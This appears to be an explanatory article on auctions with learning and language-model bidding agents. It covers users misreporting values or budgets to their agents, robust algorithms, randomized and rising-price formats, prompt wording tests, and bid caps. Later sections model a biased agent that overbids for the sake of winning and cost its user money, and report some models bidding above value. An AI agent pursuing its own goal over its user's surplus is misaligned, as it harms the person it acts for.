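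In first-price auctions, learning agents don't get stuck this way. The winner pays its own bid, so an agent that bids far above its rival learns that a lower bid would have earned more. If it bids below the rival's reported value, the rival learns that it could win at a profit. The two agents' bids therefore settle close to the lower reported value, and the agent with the higher reported value wins.

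That is the outcome of a second-price auction between honest bidders, so the users have no reason to lie. If the 40-cent user reported $1, they would win at about 50 cents and lose 10 cents each time. The 50-cent user wins at about 40 cents with an honest report, and no other report would win at a lower price. If the agent bid the reported value, this user would have to understate their value to earn anything.

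The abstract of the auction paper states this result without conditions, but the proof applies only to two agents that use "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose a bid that has done clearly worse than another so far. The proof also assumes that the long-run pattern of bids stabilises. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture from their simulations that the result holds for multiplicative-weights agents without this assumption.

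Low regret alone doesn't guarantee the result. Suppose an item is worth $1 to each of two users, and their agents always place identical bids, bidding 0, 46, 64 and 73 cents equally often. Ties are broken at random, so each agent earns about 27 cents per auction on average. If one agent had instead placed the same bid in every auction, its best choice would have been 47 cents, which would have earned it 26.5 cents per auction. Neither agent therefore has any regret, yet the average price is 46 cents, whereas the theorem predicts a price close to $1. Agents programmed to follow this pattern, and to switch to ordinary learning if the other departs from it, would still count as regret-minimising.

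Users also have reason to lie to their agents when a first-price auction sells two ad positions at once. In one example, a click is worth $1 to each of two users, and the top position gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one. In equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as the system allows and the other reports only 54 cents. The seller then receives 11% of the total value of the clicks, compared with 31% when both users are honest. If both exaggerate, both lose money, so each would prefer to exaggerate while the other underreports. These figures come from a formula that fits the simulations closely, but Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved that it describes the agents' behaviour.

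### When rivals react to the report

This reversal is not a case of the within-range identity under the definitions in Dube's preprint, which hold rivals' bids fixed, although Dube writes that it is. In the second-price example, when both users are honest, the 50-cent user's agent bids between 40 and 50 cents. No bid against that agent would earn the 40-cent user a profit, so the within-range regret is zero and the identity implies that lying can't help. Yet the 40-cent user gains about 13 cents per auction by reporting $1, because the lie changes what the other agent learns to bid.

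The two firms provide another counterexample. When the second firm produces 1/6, the first firm's best response is also to produce 1/6, and its agent does so after an honest report. The agent's within-range regret and ordinary regret are both zero, but the firm raises its profit by 12.5% if it reports a cost of 3/8. A firm can therefore gain by misleading its agent even when the agent has almost no regret.

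The two-step proof of the identity still works if we treat an entire learning algorithm as a single "bid" and let the rivals' algorithms respond to it, because each report still selects one version of the algorithm. But within-range regret then no longer measures how well the agent does against the bids it faces, and calculating it requires rerunning the whole market for each possible report. The identity also doesn't help with predicting how the algorithms will respond, the difficult part, which Kolumbus and Nisan worked out. Dube is modest in places, writing that the identity "generalizes and renames their reversal" and that the preprint claims no more.

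Someone who tests a learning agent by replaying old auctions could make the same mistake. They might try hundreds of reports against the recorded bids and find that honesty is best every time. A live test could show the opposite, because the rivals' agents would have time to adapt to each report.

### Misstated budgets and targets

Autobidders usually take a budget or a target instead of a value. Because the agent doesn't seek profit, an advertiser that does can gain by setting its target below what a sale is worth, as in the earlier example with rising costs. Alimohammadi and colleagues ask whether an advertiser that shares the agent's goal of getting the most value within a limit could still gain by misstating that limit.

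In the model, advertisers first report their budgets or targets. The autobidders then adjust to one another until they reach an equilibrium, where none can win more value without breaking its reported limit. An advertiser won't accept an outcome that breaks its true limit, so it has little reason to overstate that limit. Understating it also seems pointless, since a smaller budget should buy less.

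Their first example shows how it could nevertheless buy more. Two advertisers compete for four ads in second-price auctions. The ads are worth 2.1, 40, 30 and 20 to the first advertiser and 1, 20, 25 and 100 to the second. The first advertiser has a budget of 20 and the second has a budget of 40. Each agent multiplies all its advertiser's values by a single number to get its bids, so a multiplier of 0.7 turns a value of 40 into a bid of 28. The researchers compare an equilibrium after an honest report with one after the first advertiser reports half its budget:

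| | First advertiser reports 20 | First advertiser reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's multiplier | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Second agent's multiplier | 0.91 | 0.217 |
| Ads the first advertiser wins | First and second | First, second and third |
| Value to the first advertiser | 42.1 | 72.1 |
| First advertiser's spending | 19.1 | 10.0 |

In the second equilibrium, the first agent bids its advertiser's full values. The second agent would have to pay 50 to win both the third and fourth ads, more than its budget, so it tries to win only the fourth and bids low on the others. The first advertiser therefore gets three ads cheaply.

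This example is weaker than it looks because the reports don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. After an honest report, multipliers of 1 and 0.4 are also an equilibrium, in which the first advertiser wins the same three ads for 18.4. A report of 10 also allows more than one division of the ads, although Alimohammadi and colleagues claim it leads to only one. Multipliers of 0.44 and 0.9 also satisfy their conditions, and the first advertiser then wins only the first ad. The lie helps if it moves the agents from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but it can also move them from a good one to a bad one.

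They also study markets with so many ads that each one is a tiny part of the total. In this model, they prove that advertisers can gain by misstating budgets or targets in both first-price and second-price auctions. The two formats give the same results here because an agent in a first-price auction that knows its rival's bid needs to bid only just above it, and so pays what it would have paid in a second-price auction. The researchers extend the result to any auction with three properties:

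- A bidder who wants profit does best by bidding its value.
- The rules treat all bidders alike.
- Multiplying every bid by the same number doesn't change who wins.

With two advertisers, they also show that any set of ads that rewards misstating a budget rewards misstating a target as well.

This model can also have several equilibria. In the example the researchers plot, the same budgets allow three, and in one of them the advertiser would win less with a slightly larger budget. They note that whenever such a perverse equilibrium exists, so does a normal one in which the advertiser wins more with a larger budget.

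The one auction that passes their test is a first-price auction in which every agent must use a single multiplier for all its bids, a restriction known as uniform bidding. The agents then have only one equilibrium, in which each multiplier is as high as the reported limits allow. Suppose an advertiser raises its reported budget:

1. The old bids still satisfy everyone's limits, so no multiplier goes down in the new equilibrium.
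2. Prices therefore stay the same or rise.
3. The other advertisers were already spending as much as their limits allowed, or bidding as high as the system permits, so they can't win any additional ads.
4. Only the advertiser with the larger budget can win more.

An advertiser therefore never gains by understating its budget, and the same argument applies to targets. But uniform bidding is a poor strategy in a first-price auction, since an agent could save money by bidding just enough for each ad. This might give advertisers a new reason to deceive the agent, by splitting a campaign into several smaller ones with different limits to get around the restriction. The model doesn't allow such splitting.

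Honesty can also be safe without this restriction if the two advertisers want similar ads. Alimohammadi and colleagues order the ads by their value to the first advertiser relative to the second, from lowest to highest. They prove that neither advertiser gains by lying if the second advertiser's values don't fall along this list and the first advertiser's relative advantage grows at a steady or slowing rate. The four-ad example is far from meeting the first condition, because its ads, in this order, are worth 100, 25, 20 and 1 to the second advertiser. The researchers conclude that advertisers have less reason to lie when competition is intense for every ad.

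In some markets, the damage from false budgets is also limited. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a result by Feng, Lucier and Slivkins showing that when advertisers in first-price auctions choose their reported budgets strategically, the total value from the ads is at least a quarter of the best possible.

### Cautious and optimistic advertisers

An advertiser that doesn't know which equilibrium its agent will reach can compare an honest report with a false one in different ways. Alimohammadi and colleagues call an auction incentive compatible only if the worst outcome after an honest report is at least as good as the best outcome after any false one. Liaw and Zhu (2025) argue in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that this standard is too strict.

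Suppose an advertiser's true target is $10 per sale, and reporting it could lead to either 100 or 150 sales. Reporting $8 could lead to either 90 or 140. The auction fails the strict test because the best outcome of the false report, 140 sales, is better than the worst outcome of the honest one, 100. But the best outcome of the honest report, 150, is also better than the worst outcome of the false one, 90, so the test can't show which report the advertiser should prefer.

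Liaw and Zhu replace it with two tests, one comparing worst outcomes and the other comparing best outcomes. A cautious advertiser judges each report by its worst possible outcome, so honesty passes if its worst outcome is at least as good as that of any false report. An optimistic advertiser does the same with best outcomes. In the example, honesty passes both tests because its worst outcome is 100, compared with 90 for lying, and its best is 150, compared with 140.

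They prove that second-price auctions pass both tests for advertisers with targets. One proof covers any number of advertisers and lets the agents choose a separate bid for each ad. For the cautious test, it starts with the worst equilibrium for an honest advertiser and constructs another for the same advertiser after it reports a lower target:

1. The advertiser still loses every ad it lost before.
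2. It keeps an ad it won before if its new target, multiplied by the expected sales from that ad, is at least as high as the same figure for every rival. Otherwise the strongest rival gets the ad.
3. Whoever gets an ad bids an unlimited amount for it, so nobody else can afford to take it away.

The winners can bid this much without missing their targets because they pay only the second-highest bid. The advertiser gets no more ads than before, so its worst outcome after lying is no better than its worst outcome after telling the truth. A similar construction proves that the second-price auction passes the optimistic test.

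Unlimited bids make this equilibrium rather artificial. It shows that understating the target could go badly, but gives little reason to expect real agents to end up there. The researchers' other proof, which covers only two advertisers, is more convincing here because it requires uniform bidding, so agents can't choose a huge bid for one ad alone. The researchers order the ads by relative value. In any equilibrium, the first advertiser gets the ads from one end of the list and the second gets the rest. If a lower target makes the first advertiser's current set of ads too expensive, the researchers remove ads from that set one at a time until both agents are within their targets and neither can afford another ad. The first advertiser never gains an ad in this process.

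These results apply to understated targets in second-price auctions and may not hold for budgets or first-price auctions. They also don't cover an advertiser that already knows which equilibrium its agent has settled into. If an honest target of $10 has been producing 100 sales for months, the advertiser might try a target of $8, hoping to reach the equilibrium with 140 sales, though it could also end up with 90.

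## Auction rules and algorithms built for agents

Users gain from lying to their agents because of how the agents learn and how the auction sets the price, so a designer can remove the incentive by changing either one. Some language-model agents also bid badly, even in auctions where bidding the user's value is always best. Changing how the auction presents the choice can help those agents.

### A bidding algorithm that forgets old prices

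Many learning algorithms, including the multiplicative weights that Kolumbus and Nisan simulated, track the total each bid would have earned and favour the bid with the highest total. Users of these algorithms had no reason to lie in Kolumbus and Nisan's first-price auctions, where each user's value never changed. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) studies a user whose value differs from one auction to the next, and whose competitors' bids may follow any pattern. Such a user can gain by lying when using the same algorithms.

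Their example is easier to follow in whole dollars. The item is worth between $1 and $8 to the user, and the agent can bid $0, $1 or $2. There are no rivals, but the seller sets a minimum price, which is $2 for the first 500 auctions and $1 for the next 500. When the item is worth $5, the agent should bid $2 in the first half and $1 in the second. It never makes the change:

1. After 500 auctions, bidding $2 for a $5 item would have earned $1,500 in total, and bidding $1 would have earned nothing.
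2. In the second half, a bid of $1 earns $4 and a bid of $2 earns $3, so the lower bid catches up by $1 per auction.
3. It would need 1,500 auctions to catch up, and only 500 remain.

For an item worth $2.10, the higher bid leads by only $50 at the halfway point, so the agent switches to $1 after about 50 auctions. A user who values the item at $5 therefore does better by reporting $2.10. The seller also benefits from the agent's slowness to switch. With the spread of values in the example, cutting the price halfway through earns the seller at least 12.5% more than any constant price would.

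Kumar and colleagues replace the running totals with one threshold for each bid. The agent bids $2 if the value is above the $2 threshold, $1 if it is between the $1 and $2 thresholds, and $0 otherwise. After each auction it learns the lowest bid that would have won, and then adjusts the thresholds:

- It raises the threshold for every higher bid by a small fixed step, because those bids would have overpaid.
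- It moves the threshold for the lowest winning bid part of the way down towards the bid itself, so that it uses that bid more often.
- It leaves the thresholds for lower bids alone.
- If a threshold is now below its own bid, or the thresholds are out of order, it moves them to the nearest permitted values.

Suppose there are a million auctions and the fixed step is a tenth of a cent. When the minimum price falls to $1 halfway through, the $2 threshold starts to climb. It passes $5 after about 3,000 more auctions and reaches $8 after about 6,000, and from then on the agent bids $1 whatever the item is worth. An agent that keeps running totals would still bid $2 for a $5 item in all 500,000 remaining auctions.

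The new algorithm is a form of gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that would have earned more. A similar method accumulates adjustments that would push the strategy past its permitted limits, and has to undo them all when prices change. The new algorithm discards those adjustments, so it adapts faster.

The main guarantee for users limits how much they can gain by lying. If values lie between 0 and 1, the total gain over T auctions from any pattern of misreporting is at most

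8K√f × √T

Here K is the number of possible bids above zero, and f is an upper limit on how densely the user's values cluster around any one figure (1 if all values are equally likely). Dividing the limit on the total gain by T, the number of auctions, gives a limit of 8K√f/√T per auction, which halves each time T quadruples.

With two possible bids above zero and values spread evenly up to $1, a user could gain at most $16,000 by lying over a million auctions, or 1.6 cents per auction. But if the agent can bid any whole number of cents up to $1, K is 100 and the limit is 80 cents per auction, which is hardly a restriction when the item is worth at most $1. The limit would fall to 0.8 cents per auction only after about ten billion auctions. The real gain may be far smaller, since the theorem covers the worst case.

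Users don't give up much performance for this protection. The algorithm's regret also grows with √T, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth against arbitrary competing bids. An earlier algorithm with the same protection had regret that grew with T^(7/8), so its average loss per auction shrank much more slowly.

The guarantee compares honest and false reports against the same series of competing bids, so it doesn't cover a false report that is profitable because rivals' agents respond to it, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's example of the two firms.

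### Adding chance to the auction

Changing one user's algorithm may not be enough in a second-price auction, because the incentive to exaggerate comes partly from the rival's agent, which stops learning before its bids reach its user's full value. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same problem arises in any auction that is truthful (no bid ever does better than the bidder's value) and has no random element, as long as the winner makes a profit.

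The proof covers two agents that use multiplicative weights, where the losing agent learns no faster than the winning one. A losing agent that learns sufficiently faster does reach its full value, but a developer can't rely on this because the rival might learn just as fast and neither side knows in advance which agent will lose.

The remedy is to give the losing agent something to learn from. In a strictly truthful auction, bidding one's value is better than every other bid, whatever the rivals do. The researchers construct one for two bidders, with values and bids between 0 and $1:

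1. The auctioneer picks one of the bidders at random, ignoring their bids.
2. That bidder gets the item with a probability equal to their bid in dollars, so a bid of 40 cents gives a 40% chance.
3. A bidder who gets the item pays, on average, half their bid.

The auctioneer could do the same thing by drawing a price at random between 0 and $1 and selling to the chosen bidder if the bid is at least that high. A bidder who values the item at 40 cents would want to buy at any price below 40 cents and at no price above it. The expected results are:

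| Bid | Chance of getting the item | Average price if bought | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 10% | 10 cents | 3 cents |
| 40 cents | 20% | 20 cents | 4 cents |
| 60 cents | 30% | 30 cents | 3 cents |

In general, bidding b instead of the true value v costs the bidder (v − b)²/4. The auctioneer can use this auction for a random 1% of auctions and a second-price auction for the rest. The losing 40-cent agent then earns, on average, a hundredth of a cent more per auction by bidding 40 cents than by bidding 20. Over a million auctions, that adds up to $100, which is enough for the agent to learn from.

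Aggarwal and colleagues prove that learning agents converge to bidding the values their users report in any strictly truthful auction, and that adding a small random element can make any truthful auction strictly truthful. A user's gain from lying then shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the user whose true value is 40 cents could no longer profit by reporting $1. The rival's agent would learn to bid the rival's value of 50 cents, so the user would win at that price and lose 10 cents each time.

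This costs the seller revenue while the agents are learning. With values of 40 and 50 cents, the random auction sells the item only 45% of the time and brings in about 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents from a second-price auction with honest bids. If the seller must use the same rules throughout, more randomness makes the agents learn faster but keeps costing money afterward. The best compromise loses an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4) relative to the same second-price auction.

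A seller who can change the rules once does better by running the random auction first and then switching permanently to a second-price auction. The seller must fix the date of the switch in advance, since bidders might otherwise try to influence it. The loss grows roughly with √T, where T is the number of auctions. No schedule of truthful auctions can improve on that rate, because standard agents need about √T auctions to learn anything useful. For a million auctions, √T is 1,000, while T^(3/4) is about 31,600. But the proven upper limit on the loss also grows with the square of the number of bid levels. If agents bid in whole cents up to $1, that limit exceeds the total value of the million items, so it doesn't show that the loss would be small enough for the seller to accept.

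Once the agents have learned, most of the benefit goes to the seller. The honest 50-cent user used to pay less than 40 cents and now pays 40. Users gain by no longer having to work out which lie to tell.

The analysis assumes that each user's value stays the same and that agents find out what every possible bid would have earned. If values change from one auction to the next, the same agent doesn't always lose, and earlier work found that agents then learn to bid honestly in second-price auctions without added randomness. Adding randomness is therefore most useful where the same bidder would otherwise keep winning.

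### Formats that make the best bid obvious

Language-model agents often have to bid from a description of the rules, without thousands of auctions to learn from. In a second-price auction, the best bid is the user's value for the item, but seeing why takes some reasoning. Suppose the item is worth $30 to the user. A $30 bid wins nothing if a rival bids more, while a $25 bid wins the item for $1, a gain of $29, if the highest rival bid is $1. To see that $30 is still the better bid, the agent must compare the two bids against each possible rival bid separately.

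The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017, called obvious strategy-proofness. As Zhu, Shah and Parkes explain in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a bidder who sticks to the recommended strategy and has the worst possible luck must still do no worse than if they had abandoned it and had the best possible luck. This must hold at every point where the bidder might abandon the strategy.

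A rising-price auction meets this standard. The price starts at zero and goes up in steps, and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the second-last bidder left. If the item is worth $30 to a bidder and the price has reached $20, leaving guarantees a profit of zero. Staying with a plan to leave at $30 can't lose money and might make a profit, so the bidder should stay. Once the price passes $30, staying can't make a profit and might lose money, so the bidder should leave. The bidder never has to think about what the others might do.

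A rising-price auction and a sealed second-price auction give the same result if everyone bids well, because in both, the winner pays what the strongest rival was willing to pay. Any difference in agents' behavior must therefore come from how the choice is presented to them.

### Testing language models in both formats

Zhu and colleagues had language models bid in both formats. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were whole-dollar amounts drawn at random from 0 to 49. In the sealed auction, each model submitted one bid. In the rising-price auction, the price went up by 50 cents at a time, and the models didn't find out when others left. The models wrote a short plan before each decision. The researchers then measured how far the bids were from the values, with negative figures for bids that were too low:

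| Model | Mean deviation, sealed bids | Mean deviation, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low on average in the sealed auction and did better with a rising price. People, by contrast, tend to bid too high in sealed second-price auctions.

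An average shortfall of a few dollars may cost the user less than it appears to. If the item is worth $30 and both rivals bid their values, a bid of $24.70 earns about $3.44 on average, compared with $3.75 for an honest bid. The loss is small because a low bid hurts the user only when the highest rival bid falls between that bid and the item's value. Larger errors cost far more, and a bid of $15 would halve the average gain. Some sealed bids were $10 to $20 away from the item's value, but errors that large mostly disappeared in the rising-price format.

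*Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers and others, found similar results. In more than 1,000 auctions, run for under $400, language models bid closer to theory when the format was obviously strategy-proof. They also suffered from the winner's curse when the item was worth the same to every bidder. Because the two studies share authors, the 2026 result isn't an independent replication.

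It is less certain that obviousness is what helps, because a rising price also turns one difficult choice into a series of yes-or-no questions. In an experiment with people that Zhu and colleagues cite, seeing the price rise and learning when others dropped out both improved bidding, but making the decisions one at a time produced no significant further improvement.

The format can also require many more decisions than a sealed auction. An agent bidding on a $40 item may have to make about 80, at 50-cent intervals, instead of one. That may be acceptable when selling a used car, but an advertising auction lasts only a few milliseconds.

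### What the models wrote before bidding

The written plans may explain why the sealed bids were too low. The most common approach was to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about as often in second-price auctions (68% of plans) as in first-price ones (66%).

In some plans, the models made the opposite mistake and raised the bid to win more often. In one, GPT-4o decided to improve its chances by bidding $14.50 for a $14 item. Raising the bid was the main approach in 30% of Claude's plans. Models that planned to bid above the value usually did so, and the bids in this group were $1.88 too high on average.

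These bids look like those of an agent that gets a bonus for each win, but in the same plan GPT-4o described the higher bid as a way to maximise profit. The model may have misunderstood the rules rather than aimed to win for its own sake. The plan alone isn't enough to tell which, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The plans predict the bids. When a plan named an amount, the model almost always bid that amount or close to it. The largest errors came from plans with no rule that tied the bid to the value, such as "a cautious bid", and Gemma wrote most of these.

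### Explaining the rules to an agent

Where the format can't change, the auctioneer or the agent's developer can add a few sentences to the instructions. Zhu and colleagues tested 20 such changes in the sealed auction. The table gives the average distance between bid and value for six of them, counting bids that were too high and too low alike:

| Added text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
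| Sets out what happens after a win and after a loss | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| States that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, not the price | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks for the worst that could happen with each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Asks what the others expect this bidder to do | $3.16 | $3.87 |
| States that all bidders are rational and know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |

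The models improved most when they were told that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, that the others pay nothing, and that a bidder's own bid determines only which of these two cases applies. This gave them the key fact directly, so the improvement doesn't show that they had become better at reasoning.

Asking the models to predict their rivals' behavior made them bid further from their values, and even lower on average. The best bid doesn't depend on the rivals, so the question drew attention to something irrelevant. Asking what others expect had a less certain effect, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

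A model that explains its bidding better does not reliably bid better. The statement about winning and price improved bids, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated it. When the instructions asked about the worst case, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. A developer who checked only the plans would have kept the worst-case instruction instead of the statement that improved bids.

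The evidence for the two best explanations is reasonable but not conclusive. Both were statistically significant when tested as comparisons the researchers had singled out, but narrowly missed significance after a correction for all 20 changes. Neither was significant in a stricter test that treated the four models as only four observations.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a different task, where models played students ranking four schools under a procedure in which honest ranking is the best strategy. A short statement that rejection by one school doesn't hurt a student's chances at the next one reduced ranking errors from 4.2% to 0.2% of school pairs. Asking the models to think ahead to what they would do after a rejection raised errors to 7.8%.

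All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers chose them because they still made enough mistakes to study. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but under the ordinary rules these models' sealed bids were only 3 cents from the value on average, so the helpful explanations had almost nothing left to improve.

Even so, wording could mislead two of the stronger models. One version of the instructions said that the highest rival bid sets a "price to win", which the winner pays. The rules were still those of a second-price auction, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. Many of its plans correctly calculated the best bid for a first-price auction instead, which is two-thirds of the value when there are three bidders. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Developers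 therefore need to test an agent with the exact description it will receive.

### Agents with a different goal

An auction format that rewards truthful bids helps the user only if the agent seeks the user's surplus. In a second-price auction, an agent that counts each win as worth an extra 60 bids 260 for an item worth 200 to its user. An auction with a rising price wouldn't correct this. If the price reaches 230, the agent gains nothing by its own count if it leaves, and it can't do worse than that if it stays until 260. Staying is therefore obviously best for the agent, although its user loses 30 if it wins at 230.

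The bonus also gives the user a new reason to lie. The user can get the agent to bid 200 by reporting 140, but only if they know the bonus is 60. If the agent seeks only to win and disregards the reported value, no report will help, and the user needs a limit that the agent can't exceed.

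## Budgets, bid caps and other limits

An old remedy for a biased agent is to let it choose only from options the user has approved. The user must then decide which options to approve, which economists call the delegation problem. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) trace the term to Bengt Holmström's 1978 work in *Simple Delegated Choice*. The agent knows something the user doesn't, such as how good each product is, but its goals differ slightly from the user's.

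The user could instead ask the agent what it knows and apply a fixed rule that assigns an action to each possible answer. But an agent that knew the rule would give whichever answer led to the action it preferred. Any such rule that doesn't involve chance is therefore equivalent to letting the agent choose from a list of those actions.

### Choosing what to permit

Khodabakhsh and colleagues give the example of a firm that needs new equipment. The operator knows how good each machine is but doesn't pay for it. Suppose one machine costs $5,000 and is worth $8,000 to the firm, while another costs $9,000 and is usually worth $9,500. An operator who cares only about quality chooses the second, and the firm gains $500 instead of $3,000.

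A budget of $6,000 prevents this. But suppose the expensive machine is worth $15,000 in years when the firm has unusual orders to fill. In those years, the firm would gain $6,000 by buying it, but only $3,000 with the budget in place. The firm does better with the budget if fewer than about 45% of years are like this.

A budget of this kind is a threshold rule. In the researchers' model, option i is worth vᵢ to the user and vᵢ + bᵢ to the agent. The user knows every bias bᵢ, but only the agent sees the values vᵢ. A threshold rule permits every option whose bias is at most some level t. The operator ignores cost, so the bias for a machine is its price. A price cap on medical treatments works the same way if doctors earn a share of the cost.

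No known method finds the best list of permitted options quickly in every case, because the number of possible lists doubles with each option. The best threshold is easy to find, because there is at most one threshold to try per option. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that the best threshold earns the user, on average, at least a third of what the best list would. The proof requires the options' values to be independent, and the guarantee fails if the agent has an alternative of uncertain value that the user can't forbid.

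Even the best list may serve the user badly. Suppose there are ten options, each with a 10% chance of being worth almost 1 and otherwise worth nothing. If the agent's bias is 1 for the first option, 2 for the second and so on, it always takes the last option on the list, whatever it is worth. The user earns about 0.1 on average from any list, while someone who could see the values would earn about 0.65.

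### Capping a biased bidder

In the running example of a first-price auction, the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300. Suppose the agent can judge what each item is worth to the user but counts every win as worth an extra 60. Some items are worth 100 and others 300. The user can't tell them apart in advance, so the same cap has to apply to both.

| Item's value | Best bid | Agent's bid | User's loss | Bid with a cap of 150 | Loss with the cap |
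|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 3.0 | 80 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 150 | 180 | 3.0 | 150 | 0 |

The cap corrects the bid on the expensive item but not on the cheaper one. Lowering the cap to 50 would correct the bid on the cheaper item, but the user would then lose 33.3 on the expensive one.

Permitting only two bids, 50 and 150, would correct both errors, because the agent prefers 50 for the cheaper item and 150 for the other. This works only if the user has anticipated the value of every item. If an item worth 200 turns up, the agent bids 150 and the user loses 8.3, compared with 3.0 without the limit.

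When values are spread evenly from 0 to 300, the best cap is 120, which reduces the average loss from 3.0 to 2.2. This cap is lower than the 150 the user would want to bid on the most valuable item because it affects all items worth more than 180, for which the best bids run from 90 to 150 and average 120. Khodabakhsh and colleagues cite several papers that work out when the best permitted set is a single interval, such as every bid up to 120.

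### Budgets across many purchases

A budget limits total spending and leaves individual bids free. Suppose the same biased agent enters 100 auctions for items worth 200 each. It bids 130 and spends about 5,630 in total, while a loyal agent would bid 100 and spend about 3,330. The user might therefore set a budget of 3,330 to bring spending back to the right level. The result depends on whether the agent plans for the budget:

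| Agent | Average number of wins | Price per win | User's total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, no budget | 33.3 | 100 | 3,330 |
| Biased, no budget | 43.3 | 130 | 3,030 |
| Biased, bids 130 until the money runs out | 25.6 | 130 | 1,790 |
| Biased, spreads the budget over all 100 auctions | 33.3 | 100 | 3,330 |

An agent that bids 130 until it runs out of money misses later purchases that would have earned the user 70 each, so the budget makes the user worse off. An agent that spreads the same budget evenly can afford to bid only 100, which happens to be the best bid. To set this budget, the user would need to know how much a loyal agent would spend.

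Budgets are more useful against worse agents. An agent that bids 250 loses the user 50 on every win, or about 4,170 over the 100 auctions without a budget. The same budget stops it after about 13 wins, limiting the loss to about 670.

### Limits that reward lying

A limit can also give the user a reason to lie, even to a loyal agent. Suppose the agent bids half the reported value, which is best for the user in the running example, and a cautious developer caps bids at 40% of the reported value. For an item worth 200, an honest report now leads to a bid of 80 instead of 100. The user can restore the bid of 100 by reporting a value of 250.

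Dube proves that this is an instance of a general conflict. Take a user with a particular true value, and call the bid that earns this user the most, among those that some report could have produced before the limit, the best bid. Assume there is only one, and that the limit can only replace a bid with another the agent could already have placed. No limit can then have all three of these properties:

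- The limit displaces the best bid, so an honest report leads to some other bid.
- Honesty stays optimal, so no other report earns the user more.
- The best bid stays reachable, so some report still leads to it.

To prove this, suppose that honesty stays optimal and the best bid stays reachable:

1. The limit adds no new bids, so the most the user can earn with any report is what the best bid earns.
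2. Honesty is optimal, so the honest report earns that amount.
3. Only the best bid earns that amount, so the honest report leads to the best bid, and the limit hasn't displaced it.

A limit that displaces the best bid must therefore prevent every report from producing that bid or reward the user for lying. Dube also shows that, after an honest report, the user's loss relative to the best bid equals the part no report can recover plus the part a lie would recover.

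A limit can change an agent's bid and still keep both honesty and the user's best outcome, so Dube's conclusion that "a guardrail that does real work" can't keep both is too broad. On an item worth 300, the cap of 150 reduced the biased agent's bid from 180 to 150, which is the user's best bid, so honesty is optimal. The cap earns the user 3.0, even though it doesn't displace the best bid under Dube's definition. The conflict arises when a limit leaves the agent's bid away from the user's best one, as when someone restricts an agent that was already bidding well.

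The proof also considers one user at a time. In another of Dube's examples, two users get 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both play safe. A user who cooperates alone gets 0, while the other still gets 3. If each thinks the other is equally likely to do either, playing safe is better, because it earns 3 and cooperating earns 2 on average. A rule that forbids cooperation therefore leaves each user's best option available but also removes the outcome in which both get 4.

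### A soft cap and a hard cap

Dube's main example is a soft cap that leaves bids up to 40 unchanged and keeps only 40% of anything above that:

c(b) = 40 + 0.4(b − 40), for b above 40

For an item worth 200, a loyal agent picks 100 and the cap cuts it to 64. The user's expected surplus falls from 33.3 to 29.0. If the user reports 380, the agent picks 190, the cap turns that into 100, and the surplus returns to 33.3. The more valuable the item, the more an honest user loses:

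| Item's value | Agent's bid after an honest report | Bid after the cap | Lost by reporting honestly | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 44 | 0.12 | 130 |
| 150 | 75 | 54 | 1.47 | 255 |
| 200 | 100 | 64 | 4.32 | 380 |
| 250 | 125 | 74 | 8.67 | 505 |
| 300 | 150 | 84 | 14.40 | 600 |

The last row assumes that the agent never bids more than 300. Users who know the formula can undo nearly all of the cap's effect, so the cap mostly limits users who report honestly.

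A hard cap lowers every bid above 40 to exactly 40. For the item worth 200, it leaves the user a surplus of 21.3. Reporting a different value can't increase that surplus, so honesty is optimal, but the honest user got 29.0 under the soft cap. Whether a limit gives users a reason to lie is therefore a poor guide to which limit is better for them.

### The test on 25 language models

Dube applied both caps to the bids of the 25 language models described earlier, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The models had no information about the caps. For each of the five values in the table above, Dube compared the surplus from an honest report with the surplus from the best of 25 possible reports, and averaged the differences.

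Under the soft cap, the user would have earned more with every model by overstating their value than by reporting it truthfully. The best report was between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value, and the average loss from truthful reporting ranged from 2.2 to 5.79, depending on the model. The loss was largest with the 17 models that always bid half the reported value, where it was about 15% of the 37.5 that the best bids would have earned on average.

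Smaller models had the lowest figures, which Dube attributes to imprecise bidding. For example, a model that bids too high loses less from the cap because the cap partly corrects its error.

Under the hard cap of 40, users had nothing to gain by lying to any of the models. But they lost an average of 16.2 because of the cap, nearly three times the largest average loss under the soft cap.

The headline loss of 5.79 follows mostly from arithmetic. The formula for the cap gives that loss for any model that always bids half the reported value, so the result adds little to what the models' uncapped bids had already shown.

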